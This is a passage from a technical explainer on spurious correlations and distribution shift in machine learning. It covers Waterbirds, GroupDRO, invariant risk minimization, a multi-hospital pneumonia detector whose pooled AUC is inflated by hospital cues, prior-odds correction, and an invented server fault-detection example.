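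No straight boundary can do better than 84.1 per cent in both environments. With weights a on the shortcut and b on the core feature, the lower of the two accuracies is Φ((b − 2|a|)/√(a² + b²)). The fraction is at most 1, which gives 84.1 per cent, and it equals 1 only if a is zero and b is positive. Two separate classifiers, one per environment, could each reach 98.7 per cent, but choosing between them requires knowing which environment an input came from, and the input alone is not enough to determine that. For example, a shortcut of 2 with a core feature of −1 most likely means a positive case in the first environment and a negative case in the second.

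Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) extend this calculation to a network's last layer in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. In their formula, the worst group's error grows as the last layer's weights align with the difference between backgrounds for the same class, and shrinks as they align with the difference between classes on the same background. With the numbers above, the formula gives the same 91 per cent error.

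Waterbirds is a more hopeful case than the Gaussian example. The bird is visible in every picture, so the correct label for a given image never changes, and a network that recognized birds well could be accurate on both backgrounds.

### Why the shortcut comes first

When all weights are zero, the update multiplies each example's contribution by one half, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of its feature times the label. If the shortcut disagrees with the label in 5 per cent of cases, that average is 1.8 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature, so the shortcut's weight initially grows almost twice as fast.

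The shortcut then weakens the signal for the core feature. Suppose the shortcut's weight has reached 1.5 while the core weight is still near zero. Ignoring noise, an agreeing example has a margin of 3, so its factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047. A disagreeing example has a margin of −3 and a factor of 0.953. The total pull on the core weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.95 × 0.047 + 0.05 × 0.953, or about 0.09, and just over half of that comes from the rare disagreeing examples. Without them, the pull would be below 0.05 and still falling.

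For a linear classifier, this is only a delay. When the classes overlap, the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. A neural network has to learn its features as well as how to weight them, and training may end before it has learned the feature that takes longer.

### A proof for a small network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze this preference in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, for a network whose core feature is harder to learn than its shortcut. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal. This relation, called exclusive or (XOR), is the core feature. Neither entry predicts the label alone, and no linear classifier can learn the relation. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a minority of inputs, whose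 share is λ. All other entries are noise.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns XOR from only slightly more than d examples when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that when there is a strong enough shortcut, training on that many examples makes the network rely almost entirely on it. As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100 per cent on the majority and to zero on the minority.

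The proof divides training into three phases. By the end of the first, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut has the same sign as the unit's output weight, so all units use the shortcut in the right direction.

In the second phase, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow by some percentage at each step, but they start much lower. The shortcut correlates directly with the label, which gives its weights an extra push at every step. A unit can detect XOR only by combining two entries, and the corresponding push for XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d.

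The third phase takes up most of training. Majority examples have margins near a positive value γ, and minority examples have margins near −γ. The factors of the majority examples shrink roughly like e^(−γ), so the classifier nearly stops learning XOR from them. Minority examples still have large factors, but there are too few of them to compensate. The shortcut's weights keep growing, more and more slowly, as long as γ is below ln((1 − λ)/λ). For a minority of 5 per cent this limit is 2.94, close to the margin of 3 at which the pulls on the shortcut nearly cancelled in the Gaussian example.

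The theorem holds only if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so the minority must become ever rarer as the inputs get longer. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealized calculation for a single unit. In simulations with 100 entries and a large enough minority, the shortcut's weights grew past their balance point and then shrank, and several units picked up XOR around step 500. Some units specialized in XOR while others kept the shortcut. In the idealized calculation, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.28 for a minority of 5 per cent and 0.09 for one of 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, XOR would therefore take about three times as long to catch up with the shortcut.

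The proof covers only a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR later. It also assumes fresh examples at every step, and the network keeps misclassifying the minority even during training, whereas the networks trained on Waterbirds saw the same 56 minority images repeatedly and memorized them. The theorem helps explain why networks learn the shortcut first, but not why they memorize the minority images.

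A network with poor worst-group accuracy may still have learned the core feature. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, cite earlier findings that the inner layers of ordinarily trained networks still carry information about both the object and the background, and that much of the error may come from how the last layer weights this information. One method keeps the inner layers and retrains only the last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Garg and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 92.1 per cent for this method on Waterbirds. The separate sets of units in the XOR simulations would explain why it can work.

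### Giving rare examples more weight

The obvious remedy is to give the rare combinations more weight, either by multiplying their loss by a fixed number or by sampling them more often. Kumar retrained his network with all four groups sampled equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 99.7 to 96.8 per cent.

This requires somebody to label the background of every training image. A first classifier's mistakes can partly replace those labels. Garg and colleagues calculate that if a classifier's answers match the background 98 per cent of the time, and the background matches the bird 95 per cent of the time, about 72 per cent of its mistakes are minority images. Kumar instead used the blur test, which picked out 462 images, including 169 of the 240 in the minority groups. Rebalancing with these rough groups brought worst-group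 accuracy to 80.8 per cent, but he tested only this dataset, with a single run.

All such weighting faces a theoretical objection. On separable data, the maximum-margin limit does not depend on how much each example counts. An example's pull falls off as e^(−rd), where r is the length of the weight vector and d is the distance from the boundary, so multiplying its loss by c has the same effect as moving it (ln c)/r closer to the boundary. To balance Waterbirds, each waterbird on land needs about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. This has the same effect as moving the waterbird 0.83 units closer when r is 5, but only 0.04 units closer when r is 100.

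Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same fading in real networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, with 17 different weightings that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation left. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, and 78 per cent of runs agreed when only the random start differed. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, so the comparison is not quite even.)

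Part of the effect returned when Byrd and Lipton added an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. This makes sense, since the penalty stops r from growing. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton see a practical problem in this, because the effect of a weight of 10, for example, then depends on the strength of a penalty unrelated to the reason for choosing 10.

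In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained mathematically how the weights' influence fades. It fades slowly, because r grows only logarithmically, and real training stops after a finite number of steps. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites a finding that weights still matter then, through their effect on the margin and on the balance between the training data and the intended environment. That may be why rebalancing worked for Kumar. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, not groups within a class, so their experiments don't directly test the remedy for Waterbirds.

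Discarding majority examples avoids the objection, because it can remove support vectors and so change even the limiting boundary. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that researchers have seen this improve accuracy on minority groups. But reducing Waterbirds to four equal groups of 56 would leave only 224 of its 4,795 images.

### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Sagawa and colleagues changed the training objective. Their method, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), minimizes the average loss of the group whose average loss is currently highest. Groups with higher losses therefore gain weight during training. In the Gaussian example, the ideal solution is to ignore the shortcut, since any weight on it, positive or negative, raises the loss in one of the two environments. Ignoring it lowers accuracy from 98.7 to 84.1 per cent where the features agree.

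This pressure has little effect on a network that can memorize its training set. Once the network fits every example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the worst group's loss can hardly fall further. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried preventing a perfect fit, either with an L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual strength or by stopping after a few passes through the data. The table gives their test accuracies on Waterbirds, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

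| Training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | GroupDRO, average | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to a perfect fit | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Under ordinary training, preventing a perfect fit greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group, because a network that cannot fit everything lowers its average loss most by getting the large groups right. GroupDRO needed the same restriction to work well. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds even with a perfect fit, but on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the shortcut, it gained nothing until the team added a strong penalty or stopped training early. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA then rose from 41.1 per cent to between 86 and 89 per cent.

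Even with the strong penalty, the classifier generalized worst on the smallest Waterbirds group, where its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images. The gap in the largest group was 1.0 point.

GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example, and its objective covers only mixtures of the listed groups. It does nothing specific for waterbirds photographed against a city skyline, or for a shortcut nobody thought of. Published results also vary. On Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues quote worst-group accuracies of 63.3 per cent for ordinary training and 90.7 per cent for GroupDRO, while Park and colleagues quote 69.1 and 78.6 per cent. The two GroupDRO figures are 12 points apart, so small differences between methods in different papers mean little.

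### Penalizing cues that vary between environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires training data from at least two environments and a record of which environment each example came from, but nobody has to name the shortcut. The aim is to find features for which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss. If all the classifier's scores are multiplied by a number v, the penalty for each environment is the square of the rate at which the loss there changes with v, measured at v = 1. It is zero if scaling the scores slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment.

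Suppose a yes-or-no shortcut agrees with the label 70 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in another. In the pooled data it agrees 80 per cent of the time, so ordinary training on the shortcut alone gives it a score of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Let v be a multiplier on this score. At v = 1, the loss in an environment where the agreement is p changes with v at the rate 1.39 × (0.8 − p). That rate is +0.14 in the first environment, where the classifier is overconfident, and −0.14 in the second, where it is underconfident. The two rates cancel in the pooled loss, but the penalty squares each one before adding them, so it stays above zero. A core feature that is right 80 per cent of the time in both environments has no penalty.

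The shortcut would also have avoided the penalty if it had agreed 80 per cent of the time in both environments. IRM therefore assumes that shortcuts vary across the training environments while the core relation stays the same. Even if this holds, the original guarantee covers only linear models, and only if the training environments are diverse enough, according to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021).

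Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on text. They trained only a linear classifier, which took as input the 768 numbers that a frozen language model, DistilBERT, produced for each text. They planted shortcuts in three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots) using three methods. In one method, they flipped 20 per cent of the labels and then inserted a word that matched the label in 70 per cent of the texts in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. In the test environment, the word always indicated the wrong label.

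In the test environment, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain, from 14.7 to 72.8 per cent, came in telling thrillers from romances using film plots with inserted words. On new texts from the training environments, IRM was always less accurate, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. This makes the strength of the penalty difficult to choose, because tuning it on validation texts from those environments would lead to no penalty at all. IRM's advantage in the test environment tended to be larger when the shortcut's strength differed more between the two training environments, as the theory predicts.

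Results were less clear when the shortcut had a meaning of its own, as gender does. For ten pairs of professions, the team selected biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99 per cent of the texts in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, then reversed the association for the test. Average accuracy was 43 per cent with ordinary training and 79 per cent with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are hard to tell apart, accuracy with IRM was only 47 per cent.

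In another test, the name Morgan Freeman was paired with positive film reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. An ordinary classifier was 87.0 per cent accurate on reviews that followed this pairing and 57.4 per cent accurate on those that did not. A strong IRM penalty narrowed the gap, giving 72.6 and 67.1 per cent, but accuracy on reviews without an added name fell from 75.9 to 71.6 per cent.

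These tests suit IRM because the researchers chose environments that differed in exactly the shortcut they wanted to remove. The frozen encoder also kept the classifier from memorizing its training data. A network that fits every example with a large margin has almost no loss left to change, so the penalty nearly vanishes too. IRM's record is weaker on natural environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, on which IRM showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training. They also cite a study of whether one sentence contradicts another, in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of writing, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known shortcut. Collecting data from a second source, such as another hospital with its own marks on the X-rays, is therefore not enough, because the shortcut also has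 to be more reliable in one source than in the other.

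## A pneumonia detector in three hospitals

In medical data, the hospital can be a shortcut. If one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, any mark that identifies an X-ray's hospital also helps predict the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for reading X-rays still worked at hospitals outside their training data.

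| | Mount Sinai | NIH Clinical Center | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 42,396 | 112,120 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 12,904 | 30,805 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 63.2 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| X-rays with pneumonia | 14,515 (34.2%) | 1,353 (1.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

The team used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with about 7 million parameters, and started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs. They shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and trained the network by stochastic gradient descent with momentum to recognize nine findings, including pneumonia. Training stopped after three epochs without improvement on a separate tuning set. At Mount Sinai and NIH, 70 per cent of patients went into the training set, 10 per cent into the tuning set and 20 per cent into the test set, so no patient appeared in more than one. The team did not train any of the pneumonia networks on Indiana's X-rays.

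Zech and colleagues trained one network on data from each of the two large hospitals and a third on data from both, then tested all three without further training. The table gives their AUCs for pneumonia.

| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
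| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test data, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each hospital's data separately and 0.815 at Indiana. After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, the team added a comparison with a rule that ignores the image and ranks each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate. This rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test data.

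### Why the pooled AUC is higher than both of its parts

When a test set pools patients from different hospitals, most of the positive-negative pairs used to compute the AUC can consist of a positive from one hospital and a negative from another. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) shows that an overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs within and between groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the weights for two groups. Each weight is one group's share of all positives multiplied by the same or the other group's share of all negatives.

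The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that Zech and colleagues report imply that the pooled test set contained about 3,000 positive X-rays from Mount Sinai and 260 from NIH. That is enough to calculate the weights:

| Positive case from | Negative case from | Share of all pairs | In the right order if only the hospital counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.8% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | 50% (ties) |
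| NIH | NIH | 6.4% | 50% (ties) |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | 0% |

The rule that uses only the hospital therefore gets 73.8 per cent plus half of 24.6 per cent, which equals the team's measured AUC of 0.861. Only about a quarter of the pairs consist of two patients at the same hospital, although this is the comparison that matters to a doctor there.

Training on both hospitals mainly improved how the network ordered cross-hospital pairs. Under the same weights, its overall AUC of 0.931 and its AUCs within each hospital imply that it ordered about 98 per cent of these pairs correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the network trained on NIH alone and 89 per cent for the one trained on Mount Sinai alone. Within the hospitals there was almost no improvement, as the AUC rose from 0.802 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and fell from 0.750 to 0.733 at NIH.

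Neither single-hospital network could have learned which hospital had more pneumonia, so both networks' success on cross-hospital pairs must have come from visible disease or other differences between the images. We would expect the further rise to 98 per cent from a network that had also learned the two pneumonia rates.

Pooling can also lower an AUC. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated two datasets and added a constant to all the scores in one of them, which left the ranking within each dataset unchanged. The combined AUC rose if the shifted dataset had the higher cancer rate and fell if it had the lower one.

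Pneumonia is so much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH that, for the same evidence in the image, its log-odds are 3.76 higher there. Gradient descent can therefore lower the training loss by making the network detect the hospital and add this difference to its scores for Mount Sinai images. This makes the network's probabilities more accurate as long as it is used only in those two hospitals. But it doesn't help rank the patients of a third hospital, and it can make the ranking worse if the cues that distinguished Mount Sinai from NIH vary among those patients for other reasons.

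### Recognizing the hospital from the image

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95 per cent), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98 per cent) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6 per cent).

One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different tokens. But cropping out the corners would not have solved the problem. When the team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in image processing or file compression could leave such traces throughout an image.

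The problem also exists inside a single hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 per cent in the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The team noticed this only later, when they looked through the images by hand.

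### Changing only the pneumonia rates

A network that can recognize the hospital may not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. In the table, the column for the hospital alone is calculated from the pneumonia rates by counting pairs as above, and the last two columns are the team's measurements.

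| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC of the hospital alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals pooled | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the hospitals it was trained on, the network did about as well at Indiana as on pooled data from those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, its AUC on the pooled data rose by 0.07 to 0.16 and its AUC at Indiana was lower. The pooled AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the rise can't be due to a peculiarity of Mount Sinai's patients.

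The evidence for worse performance at Indiana is weaker. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the cohort with the lowest result (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The team tested whether each network did worse at Indiana than on pooled data, but did not test the Indiana results against one another. The cohorts also differed in where their pneumonia cases came from. In the most extreme cohorts, nearly all came from one hospital, which could by itself make a network less useful elsewhere.

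*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in speech recordings. The study pooled several collections with different rates of depression. Ranking speakers by collection alone gave an AUC of 0.697, which fell to 0.501 when the researchers subsampled every collection to a depression rate of 19 per cent. The gap between a classifier's AUC on pooled data and its AUC on a collection left out of training also shrank, from 0.113 to −0.032 for one set of speech features and from 0.206 to 0.023 for another. Discarding the same number of speakers without equalizing the rates hardly changed the gap, so the smaller sample was not the cause. The remaining gaps are uncertain by about 0.07 to 0.09 in either direction, so other differences between the collections may also have contributed.

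### What the study could not separate

Indiana supplied only 39 positive X-rays, so each accounts for 2.6 per cent of the positive-negative pairs used to calculate the AUC there. At Indiana, the confidence interval for the AUC of the network trained on the other two hospitals runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Neither single-hospital network did significantly worse at Indiana than on its own hospital's test data, but with so few positive cases the comparison could easily have missed a real decline.

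The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is statistically clear. But 0.815 was the highest of the three results at Indiana, although the intervals overlap, so the drop doesn't show that training on both hospitals made the network worse there. A hospital relying on the 0.931 figure would have expected too much. The team set a separate threshold for each test set so that the network caught about 95 per cent of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it correctly cleared 70.6 per cent of X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test data but only 23.0 per cent at Indiana, where it flagged about 2,900 of the 3,807 X-rays to catch 38 of the 39 positives.

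The hospitals differed in their patients and labels as well as their pneumonia rates. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. People labelled Indiana's X-rays by reading the radiologists' reports. A rule-based text program labelled NIH's, and Mount Sinai's labels came from another program that the team had trained on hand-labelled reports. That program counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The same image might therefore count as pneumonia at Mount Sinai but not at NIH, which is concept shift. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference between the rates of 34.2 and 1.2 per cent came from the patients and how much from the labels.

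### Correcting for a different pneumonia rate

If only the pneumonia rate differs, a hospital can use the correction for label shift from the first section, which is easiest to apply as a multiplication of the odds. Let π be the share of X-rays with pneumonia. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia for an image x are

odds = [p(x | pneumonia) / p(x | no pneumonia)] × π / (1 − π).

Under label shift, the fraction in square brackets is the same at both hospitals. Dividing the new hospital's odds by the old hospital's odds cancels it, so

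new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

At Mount Sinai the prior odds are 0.342/0.658, or 0.520. At NIH they are 0.012/0.988, or 0.0121. To use a model from Mount Sinai at NIH, we therefore multiply its odds by about 1/43:

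| Probability at Mount Sinai | Corrected probability at NIH |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26% |
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 70% |

An image at NIH would need an uncorrected probability of about 97.7 per cent before pneumonia was more likely than not.

The correction is accurate only if the model's original probabilities are. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size after the correction, but the resulting error in the probability can grow or shrink. For example, if a model assigns a 50 per cent probability of pneumonia to a group of patients of whom 62 per cent have it, the corrected probability is 2.3 per cent when it should be 3.7 per cent. The error shrinks from 12 percentage points to 1.4, but the corrected probability is still more than a third too low.

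This correction would not have been enough between Mount Sinai and NIH. Pure label shift leaves a frozen network's AUC unchanged, but the Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, and the NIH network's fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The correction can't recover this loss because it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which doesn't change how the patients are ranked.

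About 10.3 per cent of all X-rays from the two hospitals show pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of NIH's. If the network trained on both hospitals recognizes NIH's images, it has already lowered its probabilities for them, so dividing the odds by 9.4 to correct for the difference would count NIH's low rate twice. At Indiana, it is unclear which rate the network's probabilities reflect, so there is no known rate to correct from.

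The new hospital's rate may also be unknown. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it from unlabelled cases, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes. The procedure starts with the old rate, corrects the model's probabilities for the new cases, takes their average as the new estimate of the rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), it reliably finds the true rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated and is also reasonably accurate on the new cases. The new hospital can't check either condition without some labelled cases of its own.

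In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested the prior-odds correction on data from four American medical centres. Their models use a patient's records to predict whether an infection will resist a given antibiotic before the laboratory result is available. The team trained the models on three centres at a time and tested them on the fourth. In five tests, the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points. The correction improved calibration in four of these tests and reduced the average calibration error across all five from 0.061 to 0.037.

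The team also resampled the test cases to create a resistance rate of 40 per cent, and the correction cut the median error from 0.20 to 0.06. But the resampling left the scores within each class unchanged, which guaranteed the condition that the correction needs. The tests on real centres are more informative, although they also favoured the correction, because the team used the actual resistance rate of the test cases, whereas a hospital would have to estimate it from past records.

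### Does knowing the site help?

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also trained models on all four centres with and without an input that named the centre, and the median AUC differed by less than 0.001. GroupDRO, with each centre as a group, did no better than ordinary pooling at the one centre where the team reported the comparison (0.711 against 0.720).

Naming the hospital would probably have changed little in the pneumonia study too, because the network could already identify it from the image. An input that doesn't improve a model may be irrelevant, or it may repeat information in the other inputs. Comparing the pooled AUC with the AUCs within each centre is a better test of whether a model gains from recognizing the centre. For the antibiotic models the two were almost the same, with medians of 0.708 and 0.710. Resistance rates were also fairly similar across the centres, so there was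 less to gain from recognizing one. A few models showed a gap, including the one for meropenem in blood infections, where the pooled AUC was 0.835 and the AUCs in centres with enough cases to measure ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

*When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which site largely determined diagnosis. The task was to recognize Parkinson's disease from 159 measurements of how 133 people walked across a pressure-sensitive walkway. One site contributed 49 patients and no healthy controls, and another contributed 49 controls and no patients. Only the third site, in Seattle, had both, with 16 patients and 19 controls.

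| Information used | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Site only | All sites | 0.955 |
| Gait only | All sites | 0.882 |
| Site, age, sex and gait | All sites | 0.950 |
| Gait only | Seattle, after training in Seattle | 0.668 |
| Gait only | Seattle, after training on the other two sites | 0.576 |

No person was in both the training and the test data, but this usual precaution doesn't help when every test set contains new people from the same lopsided sites. Sifat and colleagues showed this by shuffling the diagnoses within each site and training again. This made the labels in Seattle random but didn't change those at the two sites that each had only one diagnosis. The average AUC was still 0.867, compared with 0.908 for the same training procedure on the true labels.

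Gait may still carry information about Parkinson's disease. With only 35 people in Seattle, the confidence interval for that result runs from 0.477 to 0.836, which includes both chance and useful performance. The prior-odds correction can't help when a site has only patients or only controls, because the site's prior odds are then infinite or zero, and no finite factor relates them to another clinic's.

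### Local labels and thresholds

If a hospital can label some of its own cases, it can adjust the decision thresholds directly instead of calculating them from disease rates. Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CalibCause* with networks that grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 on photographs of the retina. They trained on two collections of photographs and tested on a third. The hardest case was EyePACS, a large collection from American screening clinics. They measured agreement with the human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes an error by the square of its distance in grades. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

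A network trained with EyePACS images reached a kappa of 0.746 on EyePACS. The same design trained without them reached 0.524. The team then kept this second network's weights fixed and changed only how they converted its output into a grade. They averaged the five grades, weighted by the network's probabilities, and used 200 labelled EyePACS images to choose four cut-points on that scale. Kappa rose to an average of 0.597 over 30 random choices of the 200 images. For another version of the network, it rose from 0.533 to 0.621.

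The new decision rule might have helped on any collection, so the team also applied it to the network trained with EyePACS, whose kappa rose by only 0.011. Most of the gain on the unfamiliar collection therefore came from moving the cut-points to suit that collection. Sulman and colleagues attribute this to graders drawing the lines between grades differently. But the best cut-points also depend on how common each grade is, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

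New cut-points recovered about a third of the lost agreement. The rest of the loss may come from differences in the photographs or from the smaller training set, since leaving out EyePACS removed about two thirds of the images. A plain network without the team's additions gained only 0.018 from new cut-points, and one collection and one training run are not enough to explain the difference. The team had also trained its main network to hide which collection an image came from. This did not help on unfamiliar collections, and a version without it did slightly better on EyePACS.

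Hospitals that buy a finished product often use the threshold the manufacturer has set. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested one such product, hChestXR, at its default threshold of 0.50. They used chest X-rays from 940 patients at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria, and checked the results against CT scans. For consolidation, the filling of air spaces in the lung that pneumonia often causes, the results varied widely:

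| | All four hospitals | Range across hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with consolidation | 18.3% | 4.7–27.8% |
| Share of consolidations detected | 77% | 43–86% |
| Share of other X-rays correctly cleared | 82% | 73–92% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 49% | 7–72% |

At the hospital where consolidation was rarest, these figures imply that the system detected 6 of 14 cases and raised about 77 false alarms. A low disease rate makes a larger share of alarms false, but with the system's overall detection and clearance rates, we would still expect about 17 per cent of alarms to be correct. Only 7 per cent were, because the system also cleared a smaller share of healthy X-rays and detected a smaller share of consolidations at this hospital. Under pure label shift, both rates would have been the same everywhere. The difference in clearance was statistically significant, but the difference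 in detection was not, as there were only 14 cases.

Basar and colleagues warn against overinterpreting differences between individual hospitals. Each hospital's own radiologists decided which abnormalities were visible on the X-ray, so some of the variation may come from their judgment. The study also included only patients who had needed a CT scan, and disease is probably rarer among everyone who gets a chest X-ray. If so, an even larger share of the system's alarms would be false in routine use. The researchers had only the system's yes-or-no answers, not the underlying probabilities, so they could not calculate an AUC, correct for disease rates or try another threshold.

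## A server fault detector under light and heavy load

The same input can require opposite answers in two environments. A model used in both that can't tell them apart must be wrong in at least one, however much training data it had. Server monitoring is a simple case. Programs that run for weeks without a restart tend to slow down and eventually fail because memory leaks and other small faults accumulate. Engineers call this software ageing, and one remedy is a planned restart. Rising memory use is a common symptom, but a busy server also needs more memory than an idle one.

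### One threshold for two loads

The numbers in this example are invented. Memory use is uniformly distributed within each range, half of all readings come from each load, and half of the servers under each load are ageing.

| | Memory use, healthy servers | Memory use, ageing servers |
|---|---|---|
| Light load | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Heavy load | 50–70% | 70–90% |

A classifier that receives only memory use reports ageing when that use exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 40 classifies every server correctly under light load, but under heavy load it flags every server as ageing, so half of its answers are wrong. A threshold of 70 classifies every server correctly under heavy load but flags none under light load.

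| Threshold | Errors, light load | Errors, heavy load | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 55 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 70 | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Logistic regression sets the threshold at 55. Replacing every reading x with 110 − x and swapping the two classes leaves the data unchanged. Because the classes overlap, the logistic loss has a single minimum, so the threshold there must also stay the same under this reflection, and only 55 does. No threshold between 40 and 70 makes more errors on average than 55 does, but a threshold of 40 would leave some healthy servers 30 points on the wrong side, and the logistic loss penalizes such distant mistakes heavily.

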